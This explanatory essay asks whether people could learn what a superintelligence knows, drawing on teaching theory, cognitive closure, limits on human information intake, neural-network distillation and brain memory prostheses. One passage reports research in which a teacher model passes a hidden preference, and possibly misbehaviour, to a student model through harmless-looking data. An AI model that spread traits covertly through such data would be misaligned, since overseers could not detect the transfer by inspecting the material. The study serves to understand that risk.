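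Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, told Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the experiment was "very clever and flawlessly executed". He added that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, since they did not tinker at random and avoided settings that reduced both acceleration and speed. The experiment also put theories at a disadvantage, because a few lines from someone who has had five tries are a poor substitute for lessons from an expert. It therefore doesn't show that a mother with forty winters of experience would have nothing to teach.

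The harm done by half a theory is more worrying for the engineers. A shortened explanation of why their device is dangerous could likewise make them alert to the dangers it mentions and less likely to notice the ones it leaves out.

### What "perfect" would have to mean

The students' task never changed. If the researchers had asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll, a student who understood the principles could have moved the weights outward at once. The other students would have had to start searching again, because their settings for a fast wheel would have been useless.

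The mother's module has the same weakness, because she tuned it to one lake during forty cold winters. Suppose dark, smooth ice held there on 99 mornings out of 100. Her daughter then moves to a lake fed by a fast stream, where the current thins the ice from below and ice that looks the same holds on only 90. The module would still estimate the danger at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10. The mother would also be wrong at first, but she knows why ice gets thin and would ask about streams.

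A module also has to suit the rest of the mind, because it may work perfectly in one person by making up for that person's faults. Perhaps the mother is impatient, and her judgement is good only because she has learned to feel alarm intense enough to overcome her impatience. The same alarm might keep a timid child off the ice altogether.

The module also needs a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose it forbids any crossing with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling through. The mother crosses ten times a winter, so even if every crossing were at the limit, she would have about a 4 percent chance of falling through at least once in forty winters. Her daughter takes a job on the far shore and crosses twice a day for a hundred days each winter. At the same limit, her chance over forty winters is about 55 percent. She would need a limit twenty times stricter to be as safe as her mother. But if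 she becomes a doctor and a patient is dying across the lake, she might reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 100. Even if she knew everything about the ice, she could not work out from that which limit to use, because it depends on what she wants to do with her life.

The designers could respond by making the module adjustable, so that it could learn about new lakes, adapt to the daughter's temperament and take account of her aims. She might then need far fewer frights than her mother did. But the more the module has to learn, the less it is a finished skill, and the daughter would again need experience of her own.

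### The child's right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a reason for parents not to fully form their children's minds, even if they could. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), he described rights that people can use only as adults, such as choosing a career or a religion. He called these "rights in trust" and argued that parents can violate them by closing off options before the child is old enough to choose. He discussed Amish families who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Such an education may prepare children well for Amish farming, but it leaves them badly placed to choose many other lives.

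A built-in limit on risk could rule out more of the daughter's options than a short education does. She might never seriously consider mountain rescue, deep-sea fishing or starting a business. A girl with an overcautious mother can notice the caution and rebel against it. But a daughter with the module would simply feel that these things were too dangerous, and might never suspect that someone else had made the decision.

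Ordinary parents also lack the power to control everything. *Free to Optimize* points out that a human helper is unlikely to steer every part of someone's future that the person could have steered herself, so some choices are left to her. A parent who could design a whole mind would have to leave the child those choices on purpose.

One participant in an online debate about coherent extrapolated volition doubted that parents let children form their own values out of respect for freedom. On this view, parents do so because centuries of attempts to copy their values into children have turned out badly. If that is true, a technology that copied values reliably would remove the main reason for restraint. Others replied that an AI acting on people's considered wishes would protect children's freedom if people really valued it.

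The strongest reply to Feinberg's argument is that withholding a competence also narrows a child's life. Parents who kept a child away from all language until she could choose one would leave her unable to choose much at all. A girl who cannot judge ice has fewer ways to earn a living on the lake, and she may drown at nine. Refusing the module doesn't give her the choice either, because her judgement will then depend on her genes, her upbringing and luck, none of which she chose. Feinberg could accept much of this, since he wanted children to have more education, and schools also give children competence before they can consent to it.

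His argument therefore counts more heavily against some modules than others. A module that gave the daughter an accurate sense that a crossing carries a 1 in 10,000 risk would expand her options, unless it also made her unable to accept that risk. The mother could pass on the estimate and let her daughter decide how much risk to accept. This would leave the daughter much freer than a module that made the whole decision, though it would not be completely neutral, because a module that estimates the risk of drowning but not of a lonely life on the shore reflects a view about which dangers matter.

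The mother could also add a switch that lets her daughter turn the module off at eighteen. But whether to turn it off is a question of risk, so the daughter would be using the module's sense of risk to judge the module. She would do better to watch friends who learned about ice the slow way. If they regularly cross where she feels alarm and none of them falls in, she has some reason to doubt the alarm. But if every family on the lake has bought the same module, she will have nobody to compare herself with.

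## Whether some ideas lie beyond the human mind

The chimpanzees at the sanctuary in Uganda left out the useless steps once they could see a barrier stop the rod. Quantum mechanics explains why a solid barrier stops a solid rod, but no number of demonstrations would teach a chimpanzee that explanation. Chimpanzees lack the language and mathematics people use to state the theory, and nobody expects a better teacher to change that. People might be equally unable to learn some of what a superintelligence knows, including some of the 10,000 steps against the engineers' device.

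But people differ from chimpanzees in ways that may matter here. A chimpanzee doesn't know that there is a theory it is missing, whereas people can describe problems they can't solve and write down what they can't keep in their heads. People also get past obstacles that once looked permanent. Newton could do nothing with the angel's remark about curved space-time because nobody could yet teach him the subject. Physics students now learn it in a few years, with brains no better than his. The failure of a very able listener to understand an idea is therefore weak evidence that no human could.

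### The argument for closure

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that human thought has built-in limits, a condition he called epistemic boundedness. Any theory of the mind has to include some built-in structure, and any such structure will make some beliefs easier to reach than others and put some out of reach. The girl who watched her mother on the ice for twenty mornings needed such structure to learn from what she saw. Countless rules fit her observations, and she settled on rain because that rule occurred to her early. If every possible rule had occurred to her at once, she would have had no way to choose. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the rules that can occur to humans included the truth about everything.

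Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thought humans are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People know consciousness by introspection and brains by observation, and he argued that neither could give them the concept that links the two. He still believed the link was natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it.

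*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions for claiming that something lies beyond the human mind. First, the limit must lie in the mind. People's inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because a superintelligence couldn't observe it either. Second, the limit must hold in principle, which excludes problems that people merely lack the time or money to solve. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never come up with a true theory of the matter.

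Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's evidence falls short of this standard. He describes how baffling it is that grey matter should give rise to colour and feeling, and how every attempt to explain it makes the head spin. That is evidence of what they call psychological closure, the inability to grasp a theory intuitively. It doesn't show that people could never have the theory. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in two places at once, which perhaps nobody can imagine, yet physicists use Schrödinger's equation to accurately describe how particles behave. Mathematicians likewise handle infinity with equations while struggling to picture infinite space.

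Intuition changes, too. The ideas that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space all seemed absurd when they were new.

This is a good reply to McGinn, and it fits Hills's test of understanding. A physicist who can predict the result of a new experiment and explain it to a colleague has most of the abilities on her list, even if the theory never feels right. But Vlerick and Boudry asked whether people could ever produce a true theory, whereas a superintelligence could give them one. The engineers could have the entire 10,000-step argument in a formal language, with every symbol correct, and still understand it no better than a librarian understands a physics textbook in a language she can't read.

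Vlerick and Boudry would not say that the librarian understands physics, because they think understanding requires a connected web of beliefs that bears on the facts. People may not always be able to build such a web from a theory they are given. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have only answered an argument for closure, and have not shown that no ideas lie beyond the human mind.

### Universal explainers

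David Deutsch is a British physicist who helped found quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any other being can.

His model is the universality of number systems and computers. A system with a separate symbol for each number from 1 to 1,000 cannot express 1,001. Ten digits whose values depend on their position can express every whole number, so no other notation can express more of them. Similarly, once a computer can run any program, a better one can only be faster or have more memory. Deutsch thinks human thought has become universal in this way, so a superintelligence could not reach a higher level. In his view, it might think a million times faster than a person and remember far more, but people could make up for both with time and tools.

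The part of this argument that concerns computing is solid. If a superintelligence needs a billion billion elementary operations to reach a conclusion, a clerk with enough paper could carry out the same operations by hand and get the same answer. At one operation a second he would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, but this is only a matter of speed. However, he might not understand the answer, because he could follow each instruction correctly without knowing what any of the symbols stood for.

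Deutsch wouldn't accept the clerk as an example of understanding. He thinks people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. If so, the universality of computers doesn't settle the question, because his conclusion also requires that human guesswork can reach every explanation, which nobody has proved. An endless supply of new ideas wouldn't be enough, since a machine that printed only even numbers could run forever without printing a seven. People have explained many things that once seemed inexplicable, which is encouraging, but the history of science is a biased sample because it contains only the explanations people found.

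### What a perfect teacher can do with examples

Computer scientists have studied a simpler form of the problem, in which they specify in advance every idea the learner can consider. Goldman and Kearns (1991), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagined a helpful teacher who chooses examples and a learner who discards every concept that conflicts with them. They measured how hard a set of concepts is to teach by its teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that is always enough to single out the right concept from the set.

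Suppose the engineers' device has 1,000 power settings and is safe up to some setting and dangerous above it. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs, including the cases where all or none of the settings are safe. An engineer who could ask about one setting at a time would start in the middle and halve the range with each answer. She would need about ten questions, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to give only two examples, such as "setting 637 is safe" and "setting 638 is dangerous". If the device had a million settings, the engineer would need about twenty questions, and the teacher would still need only two examples.

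Now suppose a resonance makes the device dangerous from setting 400 to setting 450 and safe everywhere else. An engineer who can think only of cut-offs will never learn this. Once she hears that 400 is dangerous and 451 is safe, no cut-off fits, and the other 998 examples cannot help her. She could memorise whether each setting is safe, but if someone then fitted a finer dial, she could not tell whether 400.5 was safe. An engineer who could think of bands would need only four examples, at 399, 400, 450 and 451.

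The first engineer has run into a limit of kind. More lessons won't help, because she cannot consider the right idea. A learner faces a limit of rate when she can consider the right idea but the lesson takes too long. The same device can produce this second limit. Suppose an engineer can think of dangerous bands, including bands only one setting wide, and the device is in fact safe at every setting. The teacher has to show her all 1,000 settings, because she could not rule out a dangerous band at any setting he skipped. A million settings would take a million examples. In this case, teaching someone by example that a device is dangerous is far easier than teaching them that it is harmless.

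Some limits on how fast ideas can be taught are much more severe. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that even with a helpful teacher, the number of examples needed to teach rules that combine conditions using only "and" and "or" can grow exponentially. One such rule is "the coil is hot and the casing is thin, or the power is high". For example, a number that doubles with each extra condition passes a billion at thirty conditions.

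Human teachers don't have to rely on examples. A teacher can tell the engineer who thinks only of cut-offs that the danger lies in a band, and that sentence adds to the ideas she can consider. The mathematics therefore shows that an idea is unteachable to humans only if there is a fixed limit to the ideas they can consider, whatever anyone tells them. Fodor thought there is such a limit, and Deutsch thinks there isn't. Teaching theory can't settle the disagreement, because nobody can list the ideas open to a human mind. Researchers can, however, measure gaps between artificial networks whose structure they know.

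### Ten bits a second

Limits on how fast people think are easier to estimate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can identify one of about a thousand possibilities.

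An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Speakers at a comfortable lecturing pace reach about 13. Slow fingers and tongues don't seem to be the main limit, because people take in information at a similar speed. In a recent record blindfold solve of a Rubik's cube, the competitor inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, so he took in nearly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18.

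At 10 bits a second, a person would take in about 10.5 billion bits, or 1.3 gigabytes, over fifty years of 16-hour days. A dial-up internet connection, which could carry up to about 50,000 bits a second according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, would deliver that in under two and a half days. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a person who absorbed information day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Storage doesn't appear to be the problem, since they estimate that the connections between a brain's neurons could hold at most about 50 terabytes, nearly 40,000 times the fifty-year total.

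The figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a wide range of results. The paper's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and puts reading English at 28 to 45. At 40 bits a second, the total over the fifty years would be 5.3 gigabytes.

The figure also counts only differences that matter to the task. It leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key and when she blinks, and it is tiny compared with what her senses receive. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye alone can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but that the argument for the low figure was "pretty airtight"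 for conscious tasks and memories. He and J. A. Pruszynski repeated the objection in a 2025 reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". The objection matters for skills such as balancing on ice, but the engineers want to follow an argument, so the conscious rate seems the right one for them.

Zheng and Meister doubt that people also absorb a great deal without noticing, and they cite an experiment with kittens. Growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. But learning that the lines in one's world lie within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the full 180, takes only about two bits, so a visible change in the brain may represent little information. Zheng and Meister concede that this doesn't rule out other kinds of unconscious learning, but they have seen no convincing proposal for how it would work.

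Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all these estimates come from people using ordinary bodies on fixed tasks. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, but only experiments can show whether it does. Jiang adds that a few words can call up much of what the listener already knows, as the mother's warning about rotten ice did for her daughter, though this would help the engineers least with the concepts they lack.

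The limit matters less for the argument itself than for what the engineers must learn first. At a minute per step and 10 bits a second, 10,000 steps carry 6 million bits, or 750 kilobytes, which is less than a thousandth of the fifty-year total. But the steps might draw on 100 unfamiliar subjects, each taking as long to learn as a university degree, say 4,800 hours. Fifty years of 16-hour days contain 292,000 hours, enough to learn about sixty of them. A hundred engineers could learn one subject each, but none of them would see why the whole argument holds. For any single engineer, this would be as final as a limit of kind. Humanity as a whole might still get past it, since longer lives or a shorter route through the subjects could let one person learn enough to follow the argument.

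The number of bits is also a poor measure of what people can work out from the information they have. The rules of chess fit on a page, but players have been discovering their consequences for centuries. If the concepts that the superintelligence has and the engineers lack were like the rules of chess, the engineers might receive them in an afternoon and spend the rest of their lives learning to use them.

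### Science at second hand

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined people who could no longer keep up with research in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in the journal *Nature*. The story is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Metahumans, people with enhanced brains, do all the important research and share it by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot use. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers, and the journal publishing the editorial has received no original research for 25 years.

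The human scientists who remain have become interpreters. Some study the translated papers. Experiments have recently confirmed one reading, the "Humphries decipherment" of ten-year-old work on the genetics of tissue compatibility between people. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them. The boldest try to find out from a distance what a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert is doing. Their portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman invention, and they don't know how it works.

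Some people in the story call this interpretive work a waste of time, comparing it to Native Americans doing research on bronze when they could get steel tools from Europe. The editorial replies that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and that humans may notice uses for a discovery that would not occur to metahumans, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary mind to the metahuman level. The existing treatment works only on an embryo whose nervous system has not begun to form, so adults cannot become metahuman.

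Chiang's metahumans make little effort to teach humans, though they aren't hostile. They publish for each other, and their advantages leave them largely unaware of human concerns. A Friendly AI would presumably put much more effort into its translations, so people could expect to learn more from it than Chiang's human scientists learn from the metahumans. It could choose the order of the lessons, watch where its pupils went wrong and try again.

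His interpreters still can't tell which papers are merely difficult and which are beyond them. Before the Humphries decipherment, the work on tissue genetics must have looked as hopeless as the rest. Steady progress would suggest that a reader only needs more time, and years without progress would make closure more likely. But even long failure could not prove that an idea was beyond human reach, because a better translation might still succeed.

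## A large neural network teaching a small one

Chiang's interpreters can't tell which papers are beyond them, partly because nobody knows how much a human mind can represent. Researchers can choose how much an artificial neural network can represent. Such a network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output. Researchers can build one network with ten times as many weights as another, use the large one to teach the small one, and count the mistakes the small one still makes.

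### How distillation works

The usual method is distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" network to match the output probabilities of a large "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

Suppose a teacher network processes a photograph of a car and gives "car" a score of 4, "lorry" 2 and "carrot" 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The results are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An ordinary label would only identify the picture as a car, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show that this car looks more like a lorry than like a carrot.

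A good teacher often gives the wrong answers probabilities too small to have much effect on the student's training. Engineers therefore divide all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 4, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. These softer probabilities make the student's mistakes about lorries and carrots count for more.

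Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which combines two penalties:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−log s] + λ × T² × [−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + p₃ log q₃)]

In the first penalty, s is the probability the student assigns to the correct label at a temperature of 1. In the second, the p's are the teacher's softened probabilities and the q's are the student's at the same temperature, T. Engineers choose λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much each penalty counts. They multiply the second by T² because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken its effect on the weights.

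Suppose one student scores the car, lorry and carrot 3, 2 and 0, and another scores them 3, 0 and 2. Both give "car" a probability of 0.71, so the first penalty is 0.35 for each. The second bracket is 1.03 for the first student and 1.09 for the other, which rated the carrot above the lorry. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and goes on to the next examples.

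Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their teacher network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained on the same 60,000 examples made 146 errors without a teacher, but only 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. This is much like Michie's comparison between pupils with a teacher and pupils with only the data. The result somewhat overstates the benefit of teaching, because the untaught network had none of the usual safeguards against memorising its examples.

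The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mainly because training had set one number, its overall tendency to answer "3", much too low. When the researchers raised that number, it got only 14 wrong. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the teacher gave for other digits, which reflected, for example, that some 2s look more like a 3 than others do. But the student had an output for "3" from the start, so it was more like an engineer who can think of dangerous bands but has never seen one than an engineer who can think only of cut-offs.

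### Teachers that are too good

A more accurate teacher produces a better student up to a point, but Cho and Hariharan (2019) found in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that it can also produce a worse one. Their small network misclassified 30.24 percent of test photographs when it learned alone. They then trained it separately with three teachers, whose error rates were 30.24, 26.70 and 23.85 percent. The student's error rates were 30.57, 30.79 and 30.95 percent respectively, so it did slightly worse with each more accurate teacher, and worse with any of them than alone.

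The student might have copied the best teacher well without benefiting, or it might have failed to copy that teacher. Cho and Hariharan tested which was true on a set of smaller images. One student's answers differed from its teacher's on 4.05 percent of the test images when the teacher was fairly small, and on 4.81 percent when the teacher was the largest. They concluded that the student was too small to imitate the largest teacher.

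Ending distillation early and letting the student finish its training on the labels alone gave better results. Ending the teacher's own training early also helped. For the best of the three teachers, this raised the teacher's error rate from 23.85 to 27.01 percent but lowered the student's from 29.35 to 29.05 percent.

In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues found that a two-layer student improved and then got worse as they increased its teacher from four layers to ten. They thought a larger teacher helps by giving better answers, but becomes too complex for the student to copy and gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the student learns less from them. Cho and Hariharan had doubted this last explanation, because making the probabilities much less extreme did not remove the problem in their tests.

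Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized network that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On one set of images, the student was right 70.16 percent of the time when trained without a teacher, 72.57 percent when the ten-layer teacher taught it directly, and 73.51 percent with a four-layer assistant in between. On a harder set, the figures were 41.09, 44.57 and 44.92 percent. The best assistants were roughly midway between teacher and student in accuracy, though not always in size. A chain of assistants of every available size improved the student's accuracy further.

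*Inplace knowledge distillation with teacher assistant* (2021) compares this to a university professor who teaches a schoolteacher, who then teaches young children. Cho and Hariharan, however, had found no benefit from the intermediate step. Their student's average error rate was 8.03 percent when it learned directly from a large network, 7.99 percent when it learned from a medium network taught by the large one, and 7.68 percent when it learned from a medium network trained on the labels alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues did find that assistants helped, but the gains in their main comparisons were modest, at about 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points over direct teaching. Each of the team's own results was the best of 120 trials, so the smallest differences may mean little.

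### A formula for the capacity gap

Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. The most thorough study of it is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They used language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. For each model they measured how far its predictions were from real text, using a loss that is lower for better models. They then fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs, and its predictions were within about 1 percent of the results:

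Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−2.55) × [1 + (Lₜ / 1.315L₀)^11.1]^(−47) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

Here Lₛ is the student's loss after distillation, Lₜ is the teacher's loss, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by learning from ordinary text. N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap for imperfect imitation. The last bracket shrinks the gap for students that are larger or train on more tokens. The other two factors widen it as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

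A student with 198 million weights, trained on 3.96 billion tokens without a teacher, would reach a loss of about 2.79, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6 percent. With a teacher whose loss is 2.2, the formula predicts a student loss of 2.58, a gap of 0.38 between the two. With a teacher at 1.9, the student's loss falls to 2.53, a typical probability of about 8 percent, and the gap grows to 0.63. With a teacher at 1.6, the student's loss rises to 2.61 and the gap grows to 1.01. The last prediction is an extrapolation, because that teacher would be far better than any in the study, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse with the best teachers in their own runs.

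Once the researchers knew a teacher's loss, knowing its size and how long it had been trained did not help them predict how well the student would do, so the teacher's size was not in itself the cause. In a separate experiment with a simple artificial puzzle, they trained a teacher of fixed size on more and more data. The student improved at first and then got worse.

They also give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a task needs 36 patterns, each with a strength of 1, and the student can represent only the first nine. The squares of the teacher's strengths can add up to at most 9, so it can use either the first nine patterns at full strength or all 36 at a strength of 0.5. Using all 36 reduces the teacher's error from 5.2 to 3, but part of its strength then goes to patterns the student cannot learn. The student copies the first nine at half strength, and its error rises from 5.2 to 5.4.

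An explanation of the engineers' device could fail in the same way if much of it was about concepts they cannot form. The teachers in these experiments gave the same answers to every student, but a superintelligence could notice which parts its students could use and leave out the rest. This would be a more deliberate version of stopping a teacher's training early. The engineers would then learn more, but they would still lack the 27 patterns.

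Teaching also did not raise the limit on what a student could eventually learn, which still depended on the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that, given enough text or computing power, a student does at least as well without a teacher. A good teacher helps these networks learn faster, but distillation saves effort only when the student's training is fairly short and the teacher already exists or has other uses.

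### Copying written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and developers often train smaller models on these texts. The texts contain the teacher's words but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. Training on them is closer to showing the engineers the superintelligence's 10,000 steps. Busbridge and colleagues expected their broader findings to apply to this kind of training but did not test it.

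Other researchers have since found a capacity gap in this setting, meaning that a small model does not always learn best from the strongest model's reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) does not dispute this, but examines whether the usual tests reflect how people deploy small models, and so how much the gap matters in practice. According to *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a powerful teacher's subtle, many-step reasoning may exceed what a small student can absorb. The right teacher also changes as the student learns, so the paper's method starts with weaker teachers and moves on to stronger ones.

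*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simple case in which teacher and student each decide by adding up weighted features. Suppose the teacher judges bridges by the speed of the flood, the depth of the gravel and the age of the silt, and the student's weights for all three are wrong. If the silt is equally old at every bridge in the examples, the student cannot learn how much the age matters. If the student also cannot represent the depth of the gravel, it will learn only about the speed of the flood. Better examples can solve the first problem but not the second. Examples that expose more of what the teacher knows can therefore help a large student but do little for a small one.

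### Networks with the same starting weights

The parent who wanted to give her daughter a perfect module needed it to work in a different brain. Distillation can work between networks of different designs, because the student only has to match the teacher's outputs. In Cho and Hariharan's experiments, a small image network trained without a teacher had an error rate of 8.75 percent. A teacher from the same family of designs, with an error rate of 4.96 percent, reduced this to 7.73 percent. A teacher from a different family that was about as accurate reduced it only to 8.30 percent. But some very deep teachers from the student's own family helped it even less.

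Some traits seem to transfer only between closely matched models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Broader misbehaviour could spread through harmless-looking data in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same starting weights or were a close match.

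One plausible explanation is that two copies of a network store a trait in the same weights. Training one copy to produce number sequences like the other's would then also change the weights that affect its preference for owls. In a network with different starting weights, the same training would change weights that do something else. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and that they tested only simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

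The effect may also depend on how engineers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits along with the teacher's own. Whatever the cause, a trait that passes between near-copies will not necessarily pass between unlike networks.

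These results favour copying a skill through relevant cases when the student's mind is built differently from the teacher's. The mother and her daughter have the same kind of brain, but their connections grew separately and so are less alike than those in two copies of one network. A pattern of connections that judges ice in the mother's brain might do nothing useful in her daughter's. The designers would probably have to adjust the daughter's brain until her judgements matched her mother's on thousands of patches of ice. A superintelligence whose mind had nothing in common with a human brain would have even less that it could copy directly.

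Close similarity can also let unintended traits pass from teacher to student. If the daughter's brain were an exact copy of her mother's at an earlier age, a transfer meant to carry only the ability to judge ice might also carry a fear of dogs. Checking the training material for dogs would not reveal this, just as reading the number sequences would not have revealed the preference for owls.

### Where the comparison with people fails

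People could not learn this way. The student in the worked example trained on 3.96 billion tokens, and someone reading five tokens a second for 16 hours a day would need about 38 years to read them. The largest runs, at 512 billion tokens, would take nearly 4,900 years. Each token also came with the teacher's probability for every other token in the vocabulary. If there were 30,000 probabilities and each carried just one bit, a person taking in 10 bits a second would need 50 minutes to absorb the list for a single token.

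Such totals can make machine learning look even less efficient than it is. Hinton and colleagues also trained a speech recogniser on about 700 million examples, but these came from only 2,000 hours of speech, which a person could hear in about four months. Adult pupils also start with decades of learning, while the student networks in these experiments usually started with none. A person may therefore need far fewer examples when the lesson builds on what she already knows. Boyd's boxer, for example, learned how to fight a left-hander from one remark.

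The program also adjusts every weight in the student directly. A human teacher can only speak, draw or demonstrate, and the pupil's brain has to make its own changes. In this respect, distillation is more like a mental upgrade than an explanation, even when the training material is written reasons.

A student network can match its teacher's outputs without understanding them. The network that recognised 3s it had never seen applied its knowledge correctly to new cases, which is part of what Hills requires for understanding. But it could not explain what makes a digit a 3, and its training did not reward it for doing so. A model trained on written reasoning can produce an explanation, but it may have learned what such explanations look like without learning when they apply.

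An average score also doesn't show where a student fails. When Busbridge and colleagues compared their 198-million-weight student with its teachers, they found signs that it had not properly learned unlikely outcomes. A dangerous device could well be one of those unlikely outcomes. The small image network gave a different answer from its largest teacher on only 4.81 percent of test images. If the engineers differed from the superintelligence that rarely on old designs, they would still have to ask it again to find out whether it agreed with them about their low-power redesign.

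## Changing the human brain so that it can understand

Nobody can adjust the connections in a human brain the way a distillation program can adjust every weight in a student network, so a superintelligence that wanted to upgrade the engineers would have to invent a method first. But researchers have changed what animals and people can remember or see by acting directly on their brains, and their results give some idea of how much remains to be invented.

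### What researchers have written into brains

Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, copied activity from the brains of trained rats into those of less-trained rats. In the memory task, a lever appeared on the left or the right and the rat pressed it. After a delay, during which the rat had to poke its nose into a hole on the opposite wall, both levers appeared, and it got water for pressing the one it had not pressed before. Fine wires recorded cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories, and a mathematical model identified the firing patterns that went with correct choices.

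The six donor rats had practised with long delays. The five recipients knew the order of the steps but had never waited longer than the one to three seconds the nose poke took. A donor and a recipient worked at the same time in separate chambers, with the same lever appearing in both. When the donor's hippocampus produced a good pattern, the equipment sent a copy to the recipient's hippocampus as weak electrical pulses. The recipient then faced a delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds. It chose correctly more often than after the same delays without the pulses, though less often than fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns did not help, and neither did the right pattern delivered three seconds late.

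In what Deadwyler and colleagues call a transfer of memory, the recipient already had the information, a single bit (left or right), because it had just pressed the same lever as the donor. The pulses seem to have helped it remember that bit for up to 16 seconds. They did not teach it the rule, which it knew before the experiment began.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested a related method on people. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), the eight patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The team recorded each patient's hippocampus while the patient remembered images correctly, built a code from those recordings and played it back to the same patient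 during later trials. Patients did 37 percent better than their baseline at picking out an image after a short delay, and 35 percent better at recognising photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. Hampson described the device as boosting memory, not replacing it.

The 2018 code did not depend on what the patient was looking at. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to write specific content into memory. For each of 14 epilepsy patients, they derived separate codes for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, then stimulated the hippocampus with one of these codes while the patient looked at a picture. Sixty-seven combinations of patient and category had enough trials to analyse. When the code matched the picture, later memory was significantly better in 9 combinations and worse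 in 5. When the code was for a different category, memory was better in 7 and worse in 9.

These results are weak. Each combination rested on only six or seven trials with the matching code, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at about 10 percent. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, about three of the 67 comparisons would look significant by chance. Nearly all the gains came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The researchers also suspect that their codes were less specific than intended, partly because people notice different things. One patient looking at a penguin on an iceberg may attend to the penguin, and another to the ice. So the team could not cleanly isolate the concept "animal" using electrodes in the hippocampus, even though the patients had known the concept since infancy.

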